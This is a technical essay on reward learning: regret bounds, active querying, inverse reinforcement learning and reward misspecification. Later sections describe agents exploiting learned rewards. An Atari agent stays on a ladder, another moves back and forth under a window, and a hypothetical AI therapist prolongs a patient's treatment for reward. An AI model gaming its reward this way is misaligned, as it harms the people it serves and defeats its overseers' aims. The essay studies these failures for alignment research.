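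These bounds shrink on easier problems. If the best policy loses only 1,000 in total, rather than close to the maximum of 100,000, the regret bound falls to the order of 630. If the losses never change, its leading term disappears. If the losses are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, regret grows at most like a power of log T. This case is closest to a fixed but noisy reward, but the logarithmic bound helps only when T is large. One such bound sums H² log T divided by the gap between each inferior action and the best one. If every gap is 1, the sum is about 276,000 at the sizes above, far more than the maximum of 100,000.

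When the learner doesn't know the transitions, regret is at least of the order of √(H²SAT), or 20,000. Li, Tsuchiya and Yamanishi point out that this holds even if the learner sees every loss after each episode and the losses never change, so all of this regret comes from learning where actions lead. With known transitions, the same unchanging losses would remove the leading term, so the advantage of knowing the dynamics in this case is much larger than the gap between 6,300 and 20,000. But unknown transitions add regret only where the possible next states differ in future value. If an action might lead to either of two rooms with the same future value, the learner loses nothing by not knowing the odds.

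The form of the feedback can matter as much as the dynamics. *From Dueling Bandits to Episodic MDPs* (Tsuchiya, Ito and Luo, 2026) studies a learner that picks two of K options at every state and sees only which one wins. The pair it picks can also change the next state, as when a shop's recommendations affect what a customer looks at next. The paper measures an option's loss by its Borda score, the probability that it beats an opponent drawn at random. Regret is on the order of (H³SK)^(1/3) · T^(2/3). With two options there are four ordered pairs, which matches A = 4, and the formula gives about 27,000.

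Regret grows faster here because the learner has to accept lower reward to get useful comparisons. Suppose each informative observation adds c to the regret, and after n of them the learner still loses about 1/√n per episode. The total regret is then cn + T/√n. With c = 1 and T = 10,000, this is smallest at about 292 observations, where it equals 877. If every episode provided an informative observation without adding regret, the total would be around 200. The minimum total grows like T^(2/3) when observations add regret, compared with √T when they don't.

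In the hardest case that Tsuchiya and colleagues construct, every comparison that helps identify the best option also sends the learner to bad states for the rest of the episode. Each such comparison therefore adds regret proportional to H. If the chosen pair had no effect on the next state, regret would be smaller by a factor of H^(1/3), or about 12,600 instead of 27,000.

On a fixed fraction of its visits to each state, their algorithm compares two options chosen uniformly at random. It needs these random pairs because comparisons between its two current favourites would give little information about how each does against a random opponent. At the sizes used here, their formula sets the fraction at about 5%, so roughly 40% of episodes contain at least one random comparison.

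A learner may also see only the total loss for the whole episode. In *Adapting to Stochastic and Adversarial Losses in Episodic MDPs*, Ito, Jamieson and colleagues (2025) give the example of a doctor who prescribes a series of treatments but observes only the final outcome. They scale the episode's total loss to lie between 0 and 1. On the scale used here, where the loss at each step can be up to 1, their rate for known transitions becomes √(H³SAT), or about 63,000.

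| What the learner knows and sees | Order of regret | At the sizes above |
|---|---|---|
| Transitions known, losses seen along the path | √(HSAT) | 6,300 |
| Transitions unknown, all losses seen | at least √(H²SAT) | 20,000 |
| Transitions known, only comparisons seen | (H³SK)^(1/3) · T^(2/3) | 27,000 |
| Transitions known, only the episode's total seen | √(H³SAT) | 63,000 |

The figures are rough because the missing constants differ between rows and the comparison row measures loss by Borda scores. The growth of regret over time is easier to compare. With a hundred times as many episodes, the average regret per step falls from about 6% to 0.6% of the maximum in the top row, and from 27% to 6% in the comparison row.

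The proof that no algorithm can beat the comparison rate requires at least five options, at least three steps and S ≥ 2H. The figure of 27,000 for two options is therefore only what their algorithm guarantees. The lower bound does apply with five options, for which the formula gives about 37,000.

Tsuchiya and colleagues also report that unknown transitions add only lower-order terms in their setting. These terms, HSK√T and HS⁴K², are lower-order as T grows, but at the sizes above they are 200,000 and 4 billion. Both exceed the ceiling of 100,000, so the guarantee is no better than that ceiling. The first term drops below the main one only after 1.6 billion episodes, and the second only after more than 500 billion. Upper bounds can be far too pessimistic, so these numbers don't show that unknown transitions would make performance that much worse. But the theory doesn't guarantee that a learner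 with 10,000 episodes can do well without knowing the transition function.

### Which doubts are worth removing

An agent that can ask a person about rewards doesn't have to visit a state to learn its reward. Answering takes the person's time, so the agent should ask about the rewards that affect what it will do. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* illustrates this with a robot that collects food for a person. The robot can take only four steps, and can ask the person to rate a cherry, a pear, an apple or some corn. Two routes might be best. Both collect the cherry and miss the pear, but one collects the apple and the other collects the corn. The robot needs ratings only for the apple and the corn, since the cherry and the pear can't affect its choice between the routes.

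The method, known as IDRL, turns this into a rule. It keeps a set of candidate policies, each the best policy for a reward function drawn from the posterior. Write G(π) for the return of policy π, meaning its expected total reward. IDRL then makes two choices:

- the policies π₁ and π₂ for which the entropy of G(π₁) − G(π₂) is largest
- the query whose answer has the largest expected information gain about G(π₁) − G(π₂)

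It asks the query, updates the posterior and repeats. Known transitions make the rule practical, because each return is a weighted sum of rewards and the weights are the policy's occupancies. (An agent that can run its policies cheaply can also estimate the weights from trials.)

If the agent's beliefs about the rewards are Gaussian, it can choose a query by comparing variances. Suppose the robot's beliefs about the four foods are independent, each with a variance of 1. The difference in reward between the two routes is the apple's reward minus the corn's, and this difference has a variance of 2. An exact rating of the apple would lower that variance to 1, while a rating of the cherry would not change it.

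IDRL uses the difference in returns because the agent often doesn't need to know exactly which policy is best. If two policies have almost the same return, either could still plausibly be the best after hundreds of questions, but the agent would lose almost nothing by picking the worse one.

The experiments with IDRL used simulated answers, calculated from a true reward function that the agent couldn't see. In two tasks, one with a simulated swimmer and one with a simulated four-legged robot, the agent had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. It could ask for ratings of short clips of movement. The table gives the regret after 20 queries for IDRL and three other ways of choosing queries.

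| How the agent chose its queries | Swimmer | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 11.8 | 15 |
| Most information about the whole reward | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| Largest expected improvement on the best rating so far | 12.0 | 17.5 |
| IDRL | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| IDRL, candidate policies computed only once | 7.6 | 12 |

IDRL's reward model wasn't necessarily more accurate overall. IDRL first queried clips near the robot's starting position, then clips from other parts of the corridor as the learned policy began to move the robot along it. The other methods spread their queries over the whole corridor, including places that were irrelevant to improving the policy.

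IDRL's advantage depended on the task, and it took much longer to run than simpler methods. A run in the corridors took about 40 hours, compared with two to three for the others. In a driving simulation, IDRL did only slightly better than a method that chose queries to learn about the whole reward. The developers also built a neural-network version and tested it on eight standard movement tasks with 1,400 simulated comparisons. On average it learned good policies faster than the alternatives, but it roughly matched them on one two-legged walking task and did worse than random queries on a few others, including one with a running robot.

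The candidate policies can also omit the best compromise, because they include only policies that are best for some single reward function. Suppose the kitchen robot must serve one drink, and water is worth either 0 or 6 with equal probability. Asking about water would let the robot serve it when it's worth 6 and tea otherwise, which raises the average from 3 to 4. But under any single reward function, a hot drink is worth 10, which is more than water. Posterior sampling therefore produces only tea and coffee as candidates, and a question about water doesn't help the robot choose between them.

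#### Learning the whole reward

Learning only the rewards that matter for the current choice is less useful if the agent will soon work in a different environment. If someone removes a wall and the food robot can now reach the pear, it will have to ask about pears. IDRL's developers designed it to find a good policy in one environment, and they note that it may not be the best way to learn a reward that carries over to others.

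In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) choose questions for what they reveal about the whole reward function. Their method builds on Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' inverse reward design. In their example, Alice is setting up an assistant to buy plane tickets. She would pay $5 to avoid a stopover and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. She adjusts the assistant's reward function until it buys the best ticket on offer, a $7 nonstop flight. None of the mistakes she saw involved an overnight flight, so she forgets to penalise overnight flights, and the assistant later buys a ticket for one.

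The system can fix this by asking Alice to compare choices that are not the best available. It offers her two reward functions that both ignore stopovers, one that leads to buying a $6 overnight flight and one that leads to buying an $8 daytime flight. Alice picks the second, and the system learns that she would rather pay $2 more than fly overnight. Her original reward function showed only that the $7 ticket was her favourite.

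Mindermann and colleagues pick each question by the following measure:

expected information gain = entropy of the predicted answer − average entropy of the answer if the reward were known

This is the same quantity as before, calculated from the answers instead of the beliefs. For the kitchen robot's question "tea or coffee?", it is 0.99 − 0.72 = 0.27 bits, because the person's slips would leave 0.72 bits of unpredictability even if the robot knew their taste. Without the subtraction, the robot would seek the least predictable answers, even from someone who chose by tossing a coin.

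The experiments tested the method on choosing flights and on moving through a small grid with hot objects to approach and cold ones to avoid. Regret was measured after each of 20 queries, in 100 environments the system had not seen. After about five queries, even small queries chosen at random gave lower regret than ordinary inverse reward design, and actively chosen queries did better still. The simulated designer made mistakes at exactly the rate the system assumed. The experiments did not include real users, who might find it hard to compare two mediocre reward functions.

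One experiment shows the danger of tracking only the system's uncertainty. The true reward depended on combinations of features, but the system considered only simple weighted sums, so it became confident in a wrong answer. Its entropy became low while its test regret stayed high. The method also can't learn about a feature that never appears in the training environment.

The choice between the two approaches depends on how many environments the agent will face. For a single fixed task, the corridor results favour asking only about differences between plausible policies. An agent that will move between tasks has reason to ask about rewards that don't affect its current choice, because they may affect a later one.

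### Evidence that takes a journey or a payment

IDRL's developers assume that the agent can ask about any state on its list without going there. A measuring station has no such freedom. Tarbouriech and Lazaric (2019), in *Active Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, consider a single station that has to measure pollution at several sites, some of which give noisier readings than others. The station knows how it can move, and it wants an accurate average for every site. If it spends a fraction η(s) of its time at site s, where the readings have variance σ²(s), its average squared error is proportional to:

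Σ σ²(s) / η(s)

A station that could jump freely between sites would divide its time in proportion to the standard deviation σ(s). For three sites with standard deviations of 1, 1 and 2, the best shares are 25%, 25% and 50%, and the sum over sites of σ²(s) divided by the share of time is 16. If the sites are in a line with the noisiest at one end, and the station must move to a neighbouring site at every step, it has to spend half its time in the middle, whether or not it needs more readings there. The best shares become 17%, 50% and 33%, and the sum rises to 20.

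In Tarbouriech and Lazaric's algorithm, the agent doesn't know the noise levels in advance. Before each round, it uses the measured noise and its uncertainty about that noise to identify states where its estimates may still be poor, and assigns those states a high artificial reward. It then solves an ordinary planning problem with the known transitions and follows the resulting policy for longer than in the previous round. The algorithm's guarantee requires that every policy eventually visits every state. Some policies take a long time to spread their visits as planned, and the estimates are less accurate until they do.

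*Active Exploration via Experiment Design in Markov Chains* (Mutný, Janik and Krause, 2022) also uses information from one place to learn about similar places. In its example, a drone surveys where a species lives. Readings from one patch of land give information about other patches with similar water and soil, so the drone can skip many of them. The algorithm plans a route for a whole episode, then uses the path the drone actually took to plan the next route so that it fills the gaps. Repeating a single well-chosen policy would be slower, because the drone might by chance keep revisiting the same places.

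Mutný and colleagues note that their method can be used to learn rewards, and that it applies more widely than IDRL because it doesn't need a simulator that can place the agent in any state. Their formula also allows the agent to estimate a chosen weighted sum of the unknown values instead of all of them. When the transitions are known, the difference in return between two policies is such a sum. An agent could therefore plan a path through its environment to find out which of two policies is better, which would extend IDRL's aim to agents that have to move between states to collect data.

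Sometimes the agent is already in the right place but sees its reward only if it checks, and each check lowers its total, as in *Active Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose the kitchen robot serves the same person for N mornings, and checking how much the person liked the drink subtracts 20. If the robot never checks, it should bring water every day, for a total of 3N. If it serves tea on the first morning and checks, it expects 2 − 20 that day and 10 on each of the others. The two plans are equal when N is 4, and when N is larger the robot should check exactly once. If the readings were noisy, checking again would be worthwhile, but only while another reading could still change what the robot serves on enough future mornings to make up for the 20.

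The agent may also see its reward only in some circumstances. A supervisor may score the robot only when she is in the room, or a sensor may work only when someone has switched it on. Researchers call this setting a *monitored* Markov decision process. The reward counts whether or not the agent sees it, so an agent that treated unseen rewards as zero could learn to prefer actions that are observed. The agent may have to fetch the supervisor before it tries something new. It can plan this if it knows how its actions affect the supervisor as well as the kitchen. But her movements are then part of the dynamics, and the agent may not know how she moves.

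### Choosing replies for people to compare

Training a language model on human feedback raises the same problem of which questions to ask. A rater usually sees two replies to the same prompt and says which is better. The model can submit any reply for comparison without first having to reach a particular state. IDRL assumes this unrestricted access to queries, which a pollution station lacks. The model no longer has it in a longer conversation, because later states also depend on the user, and the pair of replies shown may affect what the user says next, as in Tsuchiya and colleagues' recommendation example.

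The regret bounds above are of little use for text, since they grow with the number of states. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 possible texts of just 20 tokens. An agent has to use the replies people have rated to guess the rewards of similar ones, and it needs to measure how uncertain those guesses are. The neural-network version of *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* shows one way to do this, although it was built for moving robots. It trains a network on comparisons using the logistic choice model, then keeps a probability distribution over the weights in the last layer. Samples from that distribution give different reward functions, all of which fit the comparisons reasonably well.

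One way to choose replies from such a model is *double Thompson sampling*. The agent draws a reward function and picks the reply that scores best under it, then draws again to pick a second reply for comparison, repeating the second draw until the replies differ. Suppose a model has written three replies to a prompt. Reply A has an estimated score of 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.2, reply B has 1.8 with a standard deviation of 1.0, and reply C has −3 with a standard deviation of 2.0. C scores best in fewer than 1% of draws, compared with about 42% for B, so nearly every comparison is between A and B. Whether A or B is better is the only uncertainty likely to affect which reply the model should give. An agent that asked about whatever it knew least would include C, because C's score is the most uncertain.

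Dwaracherla and colleagues tested this approach with simulated human feedback in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024). They found that their agent needed far fewer comparisons to reach high performance than agents that explored less deliberately. They also found that both the quality of the uncertainty estimates and the rule for choosing replies mattered. Double Thompson sampling can't direct exploration well if every draw from the posterior gives nearly the same scores.

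A selection rule can also only choose among replies the model has written. If the model produces a certain kind of good reply once in 10,000 attempts, a batch of 100 drafts will contain one only about 1% of the time, however high it would score. Knowing the dynamics means the model could write such a reply at any time, but it would still have to find that reply among all the other texts it could write.

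## Inferring one person's reward from choices

The kitchen robot can also learn by watching. Suppose the person gets their own drink each morning and the robot sees what they take. *Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning* turns a record of such choices into a posterior over reward functions, in four steps:

1. Propose a reward function R from the prior.
2. Use the known transition function to work out Q(s, a), the total reward the person can expect under R if they take action a in state s and act as well as possible afterwards.
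3. Calculate how likely the observed actions are, assuming that the person takes each action with a probability proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)).
4. Reweight R by this likelihood, using Bayes' rule.

The third step applies the same logistic choice model to an action's long-run value instead of its immediate reward. If the person picks tea or coffee from the counter, the long-run value equals the immediate reward, and taking tea gives the robot as much information as answering "tea" did. The robot starts with odds of 1.5 to 1 for tea. Each observed choice of tea multiplies the odds by 4, giving 6 to 1 (a probability of 0.86) after one and 24 to 1 (0.96) after two. A choice of coffee divides the odds by 4, so three choices of tea and one of coffee give the same odds as two choices of tea.

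### Why the robot needs the transitions

Now suppose the robot sees the person open the left-hand cupboard and then loses sight of them. If the robot knows that the tea is on the left and the coffee on the right, this is as informative as seeing them choose tea, and its probability for tea rises from 0.6 to 0.86. If it mistakenly believes the drinks are the other way round, the same observation lowers the probability to 0.27. If it doesn't know which cupboard holds which drink, the action is equally likely under both rewards and the probability stays at 0.6.

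The inference also depends on the exact probabilities. Suppose the tea cupboard is empty half the time, and anyone who finds it empty has to take water. Opening it is then worth 6.5 to a tea drinker and −3.5 to a coffee drinker. If the coffee cupboard is always full, a tea drinker opens the tea cupboard 76% of the time and a coffee drinker 28%. Seeing someone open the tea cupboard multiplies the odds that they want tea by about 2.7 instead of 4, which gives a probability of 0.80.

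What the person finds in the cupboard gives the robot no further evidence about the reward. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, write the probability of a whole record as the product of the person's choice probabilities and the transition probabilities. The transition probabilities are the same under every candidate reward, so these factors cancel in Bayes' rule, and the transitions affect the posterior only through the planning in step 2. If the cupboard turns out to be empty and the person ends up with water, the robot's probability for tea is still 0.80.

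Planning takes most of the computation, because every proposed reward function needs its own plan. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis use a sampler that draws a reward function and a value of β, computes the resulting policy, and checks how likely the observed actions are under it. If the new pair makes the actions more likely than the current pair does, the sampler moves to it. Otherwise it moves with probability equal to the new likelihood divided by the current one. Over a long run, the sampler spends time at each reward function in proportion to its posterior probability. Their experiments used 10,000 samples, so each demonstration required solving 10,000 planning problems.

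They also criticise a detail of Ramachandran and Amir's method. As they describe it, the method scores a reward function by exp(βΣQ) for the actions the person took, without dividing by the total for all available actions. Adding 10 to every drink in the tea row would then make that row look more probable, although it wouldn't change what a tea drinker does.

### Doing better than the person

A person who picks the drink they want, tea or coffee, 80% of the time gets an average reward of 6. A robot that has worked out which drink they want can get 10. The robot can do better by the person's own standard because it learns what they want and doesn't repeat their mistakes.

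Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis tested this on randomly generated decision problems and on mazes where each move succeeded 70% of the time. Simulated demonstrators followed the softmax rule of step 3, with varying reliability. The policies computed from the inferred rewards consistently lost less reward than the demonstrators, even when the demonstrators were nearly optimal. Three earlier methods, including Ramachandran and Amir's, didn't improve on the demonstrators on average. But the demonstrators made mistakes in exactly the way the new sampler assumed, so the experiments tested the method only when its model of the person was right.

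Economists have worked on the same problem under the name *dynamic discrete choice*. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey both fields and find that they have converged on similar mathematics. But economists explain differently why choices look random. They assume the person always picks the best option but knows something the observer doesn't, such as how tired they are that morning. The model represents this by adding a random term that only the person sees to each option's reward. If these terms follow a particular bell-shaped distribution, called an extreme value distribution, the choice probabilities are the same as in step 3.

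Suppose a tea drinker chooses coffee one day in five. If those choices are slips, the robot should always serve tea. If the person really wanted coffee on those days, the robot would do better to ask every day than to always serve tea. The robot can't tell which is true from the record of drinks alone.

The two fields also infer the reward for different purposes. Economists often want to predict how people will respond to an unprecedented change. Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily, with little variation in the rate, so past data can't show directly what a lower tax would do. Rawat and Rust describe a study that estimated Danish car buyers' preferences and then calculated how they would behave under other taxes. It found that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher fuel tax could make most citizens better off, raise more revenue and reduce carbon dioxide emissions. The method works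 because a tax changes the consequences of people's actions, while the model assumes that their preferences stay the same.

Machine learning researchers usually infer a reward function to build an agent that acts well. The largest application Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where developers inferred a reward function with 360 million parameters from 110 million trips. Route recommendations based on it improved a measure of route quality by 16–24%.

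### When the person has a different picture of the task

The calculations so far assume that the person plans with the same transition function as the robot. Suppose somebody swapped the tea and coffee overnight, and only the robot knows. The person opens the left-hand cupboard to get tea. The robot knows that coffee is now on the left and assumes the person knows this too, so it wrongly lowers its probability that the person wants tea to 0.27.

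People also leave things out of their plans to save effort. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, call a simplified picture of a task a *construal*. In their example, Alice prefers a local bakery to a fast food restaurant. The only way to reach the bakery is through an unlocked building, but she doesn't know it is unlocked, so she goes to the fast food restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows every route will conclude that she prefers fast food.

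Their solution, *inverse construal*, infers the reward and the person's picture of the transitions together. If T̃ is the transition function the person plans with, then:

P(R, T̃ | actions) ∝ P(actions | R, T̃) · P(R, T̃)

Rane and colleagues tested the method on small grids containing a pink goal, a yellow goal and blocks with passages through them. In the hardest case, a simulated walker preferred pink but ignored the passages. She reached the pink goal in one grid but went to the yellow goal in the other two, where pink was accessible only through a passage. Inferring only her reward led to the confident but wrong conclusion that she preferred yellow. Inferring her reward together with what she had noticed led to the correct conclusion that she preferred pink and hadn't noticed the passages, which explains all three walks.

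Rane and colleagues also give an upper bound on the reward an observer can lose by ignoring construals:

γ · (largest reward) / (1 − γ)² · (largest difference between T and T̃)

The difference is the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities of the next states, so it is 2 if the person thinks one open door is locked. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, the bound on the loss is then 180. But every policy's discounted total reward lies between −10 and 10, so the loss can never exceed 20. The bound is therefore uninformative for mistakes of this size, and the grids are better evidence of how much harm the wrong assumption does.

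Of a hundred people who watched the same walks, 70% identified the preferred goal in the hardest case, and 98% or 99% did in the other three. The instructions had told them that walkers might overlook the passages, and the joint program was also built to consider this possibility. Outside a grid, an observer has to guess which of countless features a person may have missed, and Rane and colleagues acknowledge that their simple model couldn't do this.

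### When the person is still learning what they like

A person can know exactly how their kitchen works and still not know which drink they prefer. Suppose they try coffee once, get a badly made cup, and drink tea for the next ten mornings. A robot might count only the teas and treat each one as independent evidence from someone who knows their own taste. It would then reach odds of more than 1.5 million to one that the person prefers tea, even though all ten choices depend on the same bad cup of coffee.

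Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, study how a robot can help someone in this position. A *multi-armed bandit* is a repeated choice among options, called arms, whose average rewards are unknown at the start. In each round of the assistive version, the person suggests an arm, and the robot chooses that arm or another. Only the person sees the resulting reward, so the robot has to infer the arms' rewards from the person's suggestions.

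If the person already knows which arm is best and makes mistakes independently from round to round, Chan and colleagues prove that the robot's total expected regret stays finite when it always uses the arm the person has suggested most often. If the person is still learning and always suggests the arm that has done best so far, the same rule can fail permanently. After an unlucky start, the person can keep suggesting the worse arm, and the robot then never tries the better one again. The robot can prevent this by trying every arm from time to time, less and less often, and otherwise following the most frequent suggestion.

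A person who does better alone can be harder for a robot to help. Someone who repeats an arm after a success and switches at random after a failure does poorly alone, because they leave even the best arm whenever it fails once. But each arm they suggest shows the robot whether the last round succeeded, so the robot has enough information to learn as well as if it saw the rewards itself. In simulations with four arms and 50 rounds, this person's regret with the robot's help was 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best strategy without help. Someone who uses Thompson sampling will eventually settle on the best arm without help, but their random draws partly hide from the robot what they have learned.

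The table gives the change in total reward when a trained robot helped each kind of simulated learner. In the right-hand column, the robot wrongly assumed the learner already knew which arm was best.

| How the person learns | Robot has the right model | Robot assumes the person already knows |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the best arm so far, with occasional random choices | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Repeats after a success, switches after a failure | +3.75 | −1.97 |
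| Thompson sampling | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| A rule designed to model human choices | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| A near-optimal rule (the Gittins index) | −0.71 | −1.50 |

The robot could have avoided the loss of 0.71 by copying the near-optimal learner, so that loss comes from imperfect training. The losses in the right-hand column are mostly larger, and in four of the five cases a robot with the wrong assumption was worse than no robot. Guessing the wrong learning strategy could also do harm. Chan and colleagues used simple rules in place of real people and don't claim to know how people learn.

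In another version, the robot moved first and either picked an arm itself or let the person choose. The trained robot began by trying the arms in turn so that the person could find out what each was like. It then watched what the person chose and spent the remaining rounds on the arm that seemed best. In the kitchen, it would serve both hot drinks for a while before treating the person's choices as evidence.

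### How means get mistaken for ends

People also choose things for what those things lead to. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. In the second case, an assistant should look for healthier ice cream instead of cooking more vegetables.

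This ambiguity causes trouble when people compare *partial trajectories*, which are short stretches of behaviour, like clips from a film. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used such comparisons to train agents on Atari games and simulated robots, with people giving feedback on less than 1% of the agents' interactions. Their choice model scores each clip by its *partial return*, the sum of the rewards within it, and applies the logistic formula to the difference between the scores. The *bootstrapped return* adds the value of the state in which the clip ends:

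- partial return: Σ r(s, a)
- bootstrapped return: Σ r(s, a) + V(last state)

V is the reward the person expects after a clip ends. Suppose the person compares two clips of the kitchen robot. The robot serves no drink in either clip, but it ends one beside the kettle and the other beside the bin. Both clips have a partial return of 0, so the partial-return model predicts that the person will choose each half the time. If the person reliably picks the kettle clip, the model can fit their choices only by assigning a reward to standing beside the kettle. A robot trained on that reward might stand there all day.

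Marklund and colleagues use a three-state example to show how much damage this can do. The agent spends most of its time in a common state with a reward of 0. If it tries to leave, it succeeds with a small probability ε and reaches a preparatory state, where the reward is −1. From there it can stay, or move to the goal for a large reward M. After the goal it always returns to the common state. The agent tries to maximise its average reward per step.

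With ε = 0.01 and M = 100, an agent that keeps heading for the goal takes 102 steps per round on average, 100 of them in the common state, and receives a total reward of 99 per round. Its average reward per step is 0.97, the best possible. The worst possible average is −1, which an agent gets by staying in the preparatory state forever.

Now suppose the agent's reward function is 97% true reward and 3% value. The table measures value relative to the common state.

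| State | True reward | Value | Mixed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Preparatory | −1 | 97.06 | 1.94 |
| Goal | 100 | 99.03 | 99.97 |

The preparatory state is almost as valuable as the goal because it is one step away. Under the mixed reward, an agent that keeps heading for the goal averages 1.00, while one that stays in the preparatory state averages 1.94. The agent therefore stays in the preparatory state, where its true average reward is −1. With these numbers, this happens once value makes up slightly more than 2% of the mixture.

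Marklund and colleagues prove that any share of value, however small, leads the agent to the worst possible average when M is large enough and ε small enough, as long as that share doesn't shrink to zero. The agent can visit the goal only rarely but can collect the small mistaken reward at every step. If ε were 0.5, with M still at 100, value would have to make up about 58% of the mixture before the agent stopped going to the goal.

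The theorem covers only this example, and a learned reward is unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value. But Marklund and colleagues show how such a mixture can arise. Suppose people compare one-step clips that start in the same state, and choose based on the value of the state where each clip ends. A partial-return model attributes those choices to the reward in that state. With unlimited data that links all the states, the fitted reward equals the value function plus a constant. In the three-state example with ε = 0.01, an agent trained on this reward stays in the preparatory state whenever M is above about 1.01.

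Longer clips would help distinguish reward from value. A clip of 102 steps in the preparatory state has a true return of −102 and ends in a state worth 97, for a bootstrapped return of −5. A typical full round earns 99 and ends back in the common state, so people would clearly prefer it to the 102-step clip. A reward function equal to value would predict the opposite choice, so the fitted function would have to change. Marklund and colleagues expect longer clips to produce a mixture of reward and value instead of pure value, but even a small share of value can trap the agent.

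#### Stuck at the top of a ladder

The clearest experimental case comes from the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to use a ladder to get a key. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz and colleagues (2018) trained agents on reward functions learned from people. In this game, the agent went to the top rung of the ladder and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues explain this as a confusion of means with ends, in which the learned reward gave credit for being close to the key. The agent can collect the final reward only once, because completing the level ends it, but it can keep collecting reward for as long as it stands on the ladder.

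In another game, Private Eye, a suspect hid in a window, and the agent moved back and forth beneath it instead of jumping up to catch him. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploits of learned rewards only when they stopped collecting new preferences during training. Continued feedback seems to have corrected the problem in these games, where a person watching clips could easily see that the agent was stuck.

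An error in the learned reward may be harder to see in other settings. Marklund and colleagues imagine an AI therapist treating a patient who washes their hands compulsively. The treatment asks the patient to resist the urge for a minute, then for longer periods. If the learned reward gives credit for each short success, the therapist could earn more reward by repeating one-minute exercises than by curing the patient, because a cured patient would stop coming. The error might be hard to notice from any single session, since each could look like good treatment.

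### Separating what people want from what they expect

One remedy is to include people's expectations in the choice model. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) use the bootstrapped return to fit a reward function r and a value function V to the same comparisons. V can then account for the preference for the kettle clip, so r need not reward standing beside the kettle.

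Marklund and Van Roy assume that a person compares clips by imagining how each would continue, and that the imagined future settles into the same long-run pattern wherever it starts. They prove that if r and V together match all of the person's preferences between clips, then r alone gives the right preferences between complete futures. V doesn't have to be correct, because the person's mistakes about how the world works affect V and change r by at most a constant. This approach handles some of the same errors as inverse construal without having to list the ways a person might misunderstand the task.

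Another model, based on *cumulative advantage*, scores each action by how far it falls short of the best available one. In the three-state example, moving on from the preparatory state has an advantage of 0 and staying has −1.97, so an agent that maximised exact advantages would go to the goal. But the advantages people have in mind depend on their beliefs. Suppose a person wants a robot to reach treasure on the right of a grid and wrongly thinks that leaving the grid on the left will bring the robot out on the right. They will prefer clips in which the robot goes left. A robot that knows the true map, and assumes the person does too, will conclude that something good is on the left.

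Marklund and Van Roy tested the bootstrapped model with two simulated people who wanted the robot to go to the top right corner of a 5-by-5 grid. One thought the robot could pass through the outer walls and come out on the opposite side, and so valued all the corners highly. The method recovered the same reward function from either person's choices, but it needed about 15,000 comparisons to bring the typical error down to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is a lot for 25 squares, and the simulated people followed the assumed choice model exactly.

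Learning was slower when the differences in value were larger, because larger differences in value hid the differences in reward. It was faster when both clips ended in the same state, since V then adds the same amount to each score and so cancels out. In the kitchen, the person would compare two routes that both end at the kettle, so any preference would have to come from what happens on the way.

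## What choices leave undetermined about a reward

A robot that watches for long enough learns exactly how often the person takes each drink. With all three on offer, a tea drinker's choices were 54% tea, 33% water and 13% coffee. If the robot knows β, the logistic choice model turns each ratio of frequencies into a difference in reward:

R(a) − R(b) = ln(P(a) / P(b)) / β

The person chooses tea four times as often as coffee, so tea's reward is ln 4 / β = 20 higher than coffee's. By the same calculation, tea's reward is 7 higher than water's. But the rewards for tea, coffee and water could be 10, −10 and 3, or 110, 90 and 103. Both sets predict the same choice frequencies, so observing more mornings won't show which set is correct.

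A reward function is *identifiable* from some kind of data if unlimited data of that kind would single it out. The kitchen robot has had only two candidates so far, and choices were enough to tell them apart. If every possible reward function is a candidate, choices alone never single one out. When two reward functions predict the same choices, the ratio of their probabilities stays what it was in the prior, however long the robot watches. This uncertainty is harmless if the same actions are best under all the remaining candidates.

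### Scale

β appears in the logistic formula only as a multiplier of the difference in reward, so doubling every reward and halving β leaves the predicted choices unchanged. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) fixes the equivalent of β at 1, which amounts to choosing a unit for the reward.

The unit of reward doesn't affect which drink is best, but it matters when the robot weighs the person's reward against something measured separately. Suppose the rewards are half as large (5, −5 and 1.5) and β is twice as large. The person still names the right drink 80% of the time, but an answer is now worth 1.5 to the robot instead of 3. If a designer has set the penalty for asking a question at 2, the robot should ask only under the original rewards. The same problem arises when comparing one person's rewards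 with another's.

A person who never makes mistakes reveals even less. If they take tea every morning, the robot learns that tea is best but not whether water is a close second. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that perfect behaviour generally doesn't determine how a person ranks the policies below the best one. In the logistic model, the person's mistakes reveal how much better one option is than another.

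### Shaping

There is more ambiguity when choices have later consequences. Let Φ be any function that assigns a number to each state, and let s′ be the state that follows s. *Potential shaping* changes the reward to:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Rawat and Rust credit Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) with showing that this leaves the best policy unchanged. The proof adds up the extra terms along a path s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, discounting each step by γ:

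[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

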